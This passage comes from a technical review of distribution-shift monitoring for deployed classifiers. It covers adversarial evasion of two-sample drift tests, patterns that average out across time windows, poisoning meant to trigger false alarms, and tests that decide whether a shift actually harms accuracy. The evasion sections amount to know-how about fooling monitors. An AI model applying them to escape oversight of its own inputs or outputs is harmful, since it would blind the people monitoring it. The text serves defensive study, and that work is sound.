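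*MONK* (2018) proposes a more robust estimate based on the median of means, which splits the data into blocks and takes a median across them, so a few outliers spoil only a few blocks. The method works only if most blocks are clean. If 50 of 1,000 reference images are hostile and each falls in a different block, the team needs more than 100 blocks, with fewer than ten images each. The method therefore protects poorly against 5% contamination spread through the sample.

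### Small changes to every input

Some attackers control the whole window and can alter every input slightly. Earlier sections covered images altered to fool the classifier. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) altered images to fool the two-sample test. They started with two samples from different distributions and made changes that people could hardly see. The attack used full knowledge of six tests, including their trained kernels. The table gives the power of some of these tests, in percent, with 500 test images.

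| Test | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 100 | 28 | 90 | 10 |
| Deep kernel | 100 | 19 | 100 | 9 |
| Domain classifier scores | 100 | 12 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Alarm from any of the six tests | 100 | 43 | 100 | 21 |
| Deep kernel trained against attacks | 100 | 91 | 100 | 98 |

Combining the six tests helped only partly, because a single altered window can lower all six statistics at once. The 43% also makes the combination look better than it is, because it counts an alarm from any test at level 0.05 without correcting for multiple testing, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 30%. Keeping the exact test secret may not be enough either, since Xu and colleagues found that attacks built for some tests also worked against others.

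To train the kernel, the defence in the last row alternates between altering the inputs to make the samples look alike and adjusting the kernel to tell them apart. On both image collections, this restored most of the power lost under attack without reducing it on unaltered images. The defence failed on other data. Under attack, the trained kernel's power fell from 61% to zero on an artificial mixture of high-dimensional Gaussian distributions, and from 53% to 23% on particle-physics measurements. Xu and colleagues suggest that these cases need more training data. The attacks changed the inputs no more than the training did, so the results do not cover larger changes.

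*How fine a change can moments see?* gave an adversary a list of statistics to evade in windows of 200 text embeddings: the mean, the covariance, the distances between neighbouring points and a measure of tail weight. The adversary evaded all of them, but MMD with a bandwidth matched to the scale of the change still separated altered windows from normal ones perfectly. When the adversary tried to evade MMD too, MMD still detected the change, and the covariance now revealed it as well.

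Whether MMD detected the shift depended on its bandwidth. In a simpler attack that preserved only the mean and covariance, MMD with the median rule had an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than guessing, while a bandwidth of a quarter of the median or less reached 1.00. This is another reason to combine several bandwidths. The experiment is weak evidence that MMD is robust to adversaries in general, because it used one optimisation method with a limited budget.

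### Changes that average out over time

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that a detector comparing two windows responds only to the average distribution in each. If the inputs vary within a window but every window has the same average distribution as the reference, no statistic can reveal the variation, even one that registers every difference between two distributions.

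The streams that escape each common windowing scheme can be characterised, and they depend strongly on window length. In one simulation, a detector with a reference of 100 points missed a designed pattern in at least 90% of runs, while a detector with a reference of 150 points detected it easily. A pattern can escape a combination of detectors only if it escapes each of them, so monitoring with different window lengths leaves fewer patterns that can go undetected.

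Hinder and colleagues also used the effect to find a leak in a water network. Pressure in the network varies with the day of the week, so one-day windows mainly flagged weekends. One-week windows averaged out the weekly pattern and mainly flagged the leak.

### Counting unusual inputs

When hostile inputs are few but individually unusual, counting unusual inputs can work better than comparing whole distributions. In the running example, suppose the team gives each image an anomaly score, sets a cut-off that 1% of normal images exceed, and raises an alarm when at least four of the 100 images in a window exceed it. The false alarm rate is 1.8%. If five of the images are hostile and each has an 80% chance of exceeding the cut-off, the rule detects 88% of such windows. A KS test on the same scores would usually miss a change in so few images.

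*API-TAIL* (2026) applies this idea to detecting providers that secretly substitute cheaper language models. Honest providers also use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and these shift all responses together. The method therefore adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch, then counts the responses that are still very unlikely under the advertised model.

With 200 requests, short responses and 10% substitution, the count detected the main substitute in 33% of trials for one advertised model and 89% for another. An MMD test never detected it for either model, because its threshold had to be high enough to cover the full range of honest settings, and the substitution's effect was too small to exceed it. The count's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services.

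Counting the queries that exceed a cut-off would do little to detect model extraction that uses ordinary-looking queries, because these would exceed the cut-off about as rarely as normal ones. A team can run both kinds of test and split the significance level between them.

### Tests that tolerate corrupted inputs

An attacker may also want to cause alarms, for example to trigger needless retraining. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attacks that hinder, exaggerate or misdirect the way a model adapts to change. Schrab and Kim protect a permutation test against false alarms of this kind by raising its threshold. If an attacker may have replaced up to t inputs, and the kernel is at most 1, the test raises an alarm only when

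MMD > permutation threshold + 2t · √2 / (size of the smaller sample).

The added term accounts for the largest change that t replacements could make to the comparison, so the false alarm rate stays at or below the test's significance level whatever the attacker inserts.

This protection raises the threshold a lot when windows are small. In the running example, tolerating five corrupted images adds 0.14 to the threshold, while the MMD of an unchanged window is typically about 0.08 in the Gaussian example used earlier. Tolerating 50 corrupted images, 5% of the reference sample, adds 1.41, which is the largest value MMD can take, so the test could never raise an alarm. With 1,500 inputs in each sample, tolerating 75 corrupted ones, also 5%, adds only 0.14.

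This tolerance also makes diluted attacks harder to detect. A test that ignores any 75 hostile queries in a window of 1,500 does not flag the 5% attack that Liu, Guo and Dong try to catch. The team has to decide whether the test should ignore a few hostile inputs or detect them.

The guarantee covers large changes to a few inputs, but not slight changes to all of them. Liu and Briol (2024) study slight changes to the whole distribution in a related task, testing whether data fit a given model, and show that existing kernel tests are not robust to them. Sun and Zou (2022), in *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*, design tests for the worst case among all distributions within a chosen MMD distance of the training samples. Their method needs training samples of both normal and shifted data, so a team could use it against a known kind of attack but not a new one.

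## Deciding whether a detected shift does harm

Once the team has confirmed that an alarm is genuine, it still has to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate. The p-value is little help, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the shift. If average brightness rises by 0.02 standard deviations, a test with 1,000 reference images and a window of 100 will almost always miss the change. With 100,000 images in each sample, the same rise is 4.5 standard errors, and the typical p-value is below 0.00001.

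That rise can lower accuracy only slightly if the right label for each image stays the same. The classifier then has a fixed chance of getting each image wrong, and the error rate is the average of these chances. Moving a share t of the probability from some images to others changes the average by at most t, so the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation between the two input distributions. If brightness follows a normal distribution and nothing else about the images changes, the total variation here is 0.8%, so accuracy falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, however small the p-value.

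A shift can have a large total variation and still leave accuracy unchanged. If a camera starts to print the date in one corner of its images, the total variation is 100%, but the classifier may ignore that corner. If the relation between images and labels changes while the distribution of images stays the same, the total variation is zero and no test on the inputs can detect the change, but accuracy can fall by any amount.

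### Large harmless shifts and inconspicuous harmful ones

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which two classes form well-separated clouds of points. The share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, which a test on the inputs would easily detect. A classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the clouds misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate stays at 2.3% after the shift.

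Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference photographs showed the objects from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and the new ones from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate on the new photographs as on the reference ones.

A shift that is hard to see in plots of the inputs can still do harm. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) used a small neural network to predict heart disease from nine variables. Its AUROC, the probability that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, was 0.85 on patients from Cleveland and Hungary. On patients from Switzerland and Long Beach it was 0.42, worse than guessing, although plots of the nine variables looked similar for both groups.

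A larger measured shift can even do less harm. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals that used different scanners from those used for the reference data. MMD was about 25 times its normal value at both hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times normal at the first hospital and 270 times at the second. Yet the AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second.

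The model's confidence also fell at the first hospital and rose at the second, so Guan and Zhou propose average confidence as a sign of harm that doesn't require labels. They tested 20 batches from each hospital, but all the batches from one hospital share a scanner, so the evidence amounts to two cases. Average confidence also fails to reveal harm when a model makes its new errors with high confidence.

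### From an alarm to an accuracy estimate

With a few labels, the team can check for harm more directly. Rabanser and colleagues use a domain classifier to choose which images to label:

1. Train the domain classifier on part of the reference sample and part of the recent inputs.
2. Apply it to the remaining recent inputs and rank them by its confidence that they came from the window.
3. Look at the images at the top of the ranking. If they are all dark or all show the same object, they suggest a cause.
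4. Have a person label some of these images.
5. Compare the deployed classifier's accuracy on them with its normal accuracy. If the drop exceeds the tolerance, treat the shift as harmful.

Like the domain classifier test, the ranking needs held-out images. A single window of 100 images therefore leaves few to rank, so the team may have to combine several windows.

In the 2019 benchmark, this procedure classed a medium rotation, displacement and zoom of handwritten digits as harmful, and the classifier's true accuracy had fallen. It classed the turntable shift as harmless, along with the slight difference in slant between the training and test 6s in MNIST. Rabanser and colleagues report that labelling one in every 100 to 1,000 images gave a good approximation of the true accuracy, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. They already had the correct label for every image, and they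 acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that such a source of labels would exist in deployment.

### Why the most unusual images give a biased estimate

Accuracy on the top-ranked images can be a poor estimate of accuracy on all the images. Suppose the last ten windows contain 1,000 images, of which 100 are unusually dark. The deployed classifier is right on 60% of the dark images and 95% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If the domain classifier ranks the dark images first and the team labels only the top 20, the team will estimate an accuracy of about 60% and greatly overstate the harm.

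The bias can also hide harm. If half of the images carry a new date stamp and another tenth are blurred, the domain classifier may rank the stamped images first because the stamp is easier to recognise. The deployed classifier handles those images well, so the team would find nothing wrong and never label a blurred one.

A random sample avoids the bias but needs more labels. With 100 random labels, the accuracy estimate in the first example has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Detecting the fall from 95% to 91.5% with 80% power at level 0.05 takes about 290 labels.

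The team can combine the two approaches by sampling at random within groups. It might label 20 of the 100 top-ranked images and 80 of the other 900, then calculate

overall accuracy = 0.1 × accuracy in the top group + 0.9 × accuracy in the rest.

This estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The main benefit is a separate but rough estimate for the dark images, which shows where the errors are. The top-ranked images are therefore most useful for finding the cause of a shift, and the labels from the random sample are most useful for measuring its effect.

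### Chest radiographs across the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines a naturally occurring shift. The study used 239,235 chest radiographs of 78,542 patients from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. A classifier predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. In March 2020, COVID-19 made a previously uncommon lung pattern frequent, while fewer patients came in with other conditions.

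They reduced each image to 512 autoencoder features and the classifier's 14 outputs, and compared samples with MMD. For the pandemic experiment, they drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods separated by a 30-day gap. The test detected the first wave and its end, both with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly stable throughout.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. Their result also shows that a drift alarm is poor evidence that measured performance has fallen. But a stable AUROC does not mean the shift was harmless to patients. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so missing it would not have counted as an error. Software also extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and a shift could have affected that software too.

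Averages can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

Further experiments show how much data the input test needed. With 4,000 images per sample, the test raised an alarm when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients over 65. To detect a rise in the share of men at the same sample size, it needed 40% of the images to be replaced. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, and a small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 radiographs.

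### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shifts

A shift can move a network's features in directions that don't affect the output of its last layer, as with the 512-feature embedding earlier. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created such shifts using two public classifiers of chest radiographs. In these classifiers, 1,013 of the 1,024 independent feature directions have no effect on any output.

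They made six such changes and tested them with MMD on samples of 200. The test on 64 principal components of the features detected all six, while the test on the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, detected none. The features had indeed changed, but no patient would have received a different prediction.

They also changed the images themselves in ten ways, such as blur, noise and rotation, each at three strengths. The feature test detected 97% of the cases and the logit test 52%. On unchanged images, both tests gave only one or two false alarms in each set of 30 windows.

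To measure harm, they calculated the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the patient has the finding, 0 if not). They then used each monitoring signal to predict this rise, testing the prediction on a kind of image change and a classifier that they had left out when fitting it. They repeated this for the loss in AUROC and in F1, a score for yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from guessing the average harm, so values below 1 mean the signal was useful.

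| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| MMD on principal components of the features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The ranking reverses because the scores measure different kinds of harm. If every logit for a finding rises by the same amount, the probabilities become wrong and the Brier score usually gets worse. But the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The team therefore has to decide which kind of performance matters before it chooses a signal.

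Only the Brier comparison was part of the original plan, and the image changes were artificial. Both classifiers were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had required in advance. With two further networks, which had AUROCs of about 0.77, the feature test again detected all the changes that did not affect the outputs, and the logit test detected none of them.

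### Tests based on disagreement between models

A label-free test can also look for inputs whose correct label the training data do not determine. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes one such test, called the Detectron. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on as many inputs in the window as possible. A classifier can rarely do both if the window resembles the training data.

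1. Train a new classifier in the same way as the deployed one. On the training images, reward correct answers. On the window, reward spreading the probability over every class except the one that the deployed classifier chose.
2. Give each window image a weight of 1/(window size + 1). With 100 window images, contradicting all of them is then worth slightly less than one correct answer on a training image.
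3. Train further classifiers, each on the window images that no earlier one has contradicted.
4. Compute the share of window images that at least one classifier contradicts.
5. Repeat the procedure on many unshifted samples of the same size, and raise an alarm if the window's share exceeds 95% of theirs.

Ginsberg tested the Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set collected to match CIFAR-10. It detected the shift in 83% of windows of 50 images. The deep kernel described earlier reached 74% with about 2,000 images from the new collection, although it was trained without class labels. Setting the Detectron's threshold took 100 unshifted runs with five classifiers each, so it needs 500 trained classifiers for the threshold and five more for each window.

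Disagreement can differ from error because the deployed classifier may be right on images where another classifier could plausibly disagree, and because a change in the labelling rule can affect errors without affecting disagreement. The result also depends on how flexible the classifiers are. In an artificial example with a curved boundary between two classes, linear classifiers could not disagree on either of two shifted groups, quadratic ones disagreed only on the more distant group, and more flexible ones disagreed on both. Large networks trained for too long disagree with the deployed model on every image, shifted or not, so the test loses its power.

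*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models for tabular data that take the training data as part of their input, so they need no training for a new task. The method briefly adjusts the last part of the model so that it disagrees with its original predictions on the window while still predicting correctly on a small labelled set. These two goals conflict on an ordinary window, which keeps the error on the labelled set high. They conflict less when the window has shifted, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

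On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts and had the best balance between detecting these and ignoring harmless ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate, so their guarantee on false alarms does not cover these results. Their proof that the error falls applies only to extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

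### Sequential bounds on the error rate

If labels arrive at all, even late, the team can test for harm itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with two confidence bounds:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. From labelled reference data, compute an upper bound U on the normal error rate.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, with high probability.
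4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This holds for any kind of shift, including a change in the labels, even if the distribution keeps changing.

Suppose the classifier gets 50 of the 1,000 reference images wrong. With an error probability of 2.5% for each bound, U is about 6.5%, so the alarm goes off once L exceeds 11.5%. If the deployment error rate is 30% from the first day, even an ideal test needs about 30 labels on average to establish that the rate exceeds 11.5%. At 20%, it needs about 120. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is longer when the rise in error is smaller.

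The method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long period with few errors delays the alarm. If the error rate is 5% over the first 10,000 labelled images and then jumps to 30%, it would take another 3,500 labels for the average to reach 11.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The monitor then controls the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

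The labeled examples also have to be representative of all the inputs. If a hospital confirms the diagnosis only for patients the classifier flags, the team won't learn about the cases the classifier missed.

### Combining a few labels with predicted ones

The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of true labels by having a second model label the remaining inputs. In its simplest form, the estimate is

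error rate = apparent error on unlabelled inputs + average of (true error − apparent error) on labelled inputs,

where the apparent error counts disagreements with the second model. Suppose the deployed classifier disagrees with the second model on 18% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled ones, it disagrees with the second model 16% of the time but is actually wrong 20% of the time. The estimate is then 18 + (20 − 16) = 22%. The correction makes the estimate unbiased however poor the second model is. A good second model also makes it less variable, so the lower bound rises sooner.

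In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. As noise in CIFAR-10 images gradually increased, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

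The predicted labels therefore shortened the delay by about 20% in the first case and 12% in the second. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a monitor with a lower limit would react later. The alarm for the language model also came earlier when the labelling model was better, at step 450 with the strongest and step 509 with the weakest.

### Early warning and direct monitoring

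The main argument for input tests is that labels often come too late. Leest and colleagues mention fraud that is discovered only after a customer complains, and loans that default months after the decision. A team that labels ten random images a day needs about 12 days to collect the 120 labels in the earlier example. An input test run on every image could detect a large shift within hours.

Kore and colleagues suggest using such alarms to decide when to collect labels. An input test can also show that the labelled sample no longer matches the patients. Suppose a hospital checks a classifier every month on labelled data from 90 men and 10 women. If the classifier is right for 95% of men and 75% of women, the measured accuracy is 93%. If women then become 90% of patients, the true accuracy falls to 77%, but the monthly check still gives 93%.

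Teams that rely on input alarms alone will investigate many harmless shifts and miss changes in the labels. They may also choose the wrong remedy. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, in which case the model may need retraining. It can also fall because a faulty step in the data pipeline replaces their activity with zeros, in which case the pipeline needs repair.

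Label-free performance estimates have the same problem. Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score by reweighting data from old labelled customers to match the new inputs. The estimate was off by 0.01 when customer behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when a pipeline fault caused the shift.

Badea and colleagues recommend using input tests, output tests and delayed labels together, and responding differently to each. If only the features have changed, the team should check the scanner and the image processing. Withdrawing the model or returning to an earlier version requires further evidence, such as a change in the outputs or a fall in measured accuracy.

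In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose testing first for a shift and then, if there is one, testing whether performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance. The first stage includes a test that uses labelled data to detect changes in the relation between inputs and labels. If a team left out that test to save money, a change in this relation alone would not trigger the second stage. Labelling a small random sample on a fixed schedule, whether or not there has been an alarm, avoids that gap.

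Dolin and colleagues also propose a test for harm that doesn't show up in an average. It records whether each prediction was correct and compares the joint distribution of inputs and correctness before and after deployment. If a classifier becomes less accurate for older patients and more accurate for younger ones by the same amount, its overall accuracy may stay the same, but the joint distribution changes.
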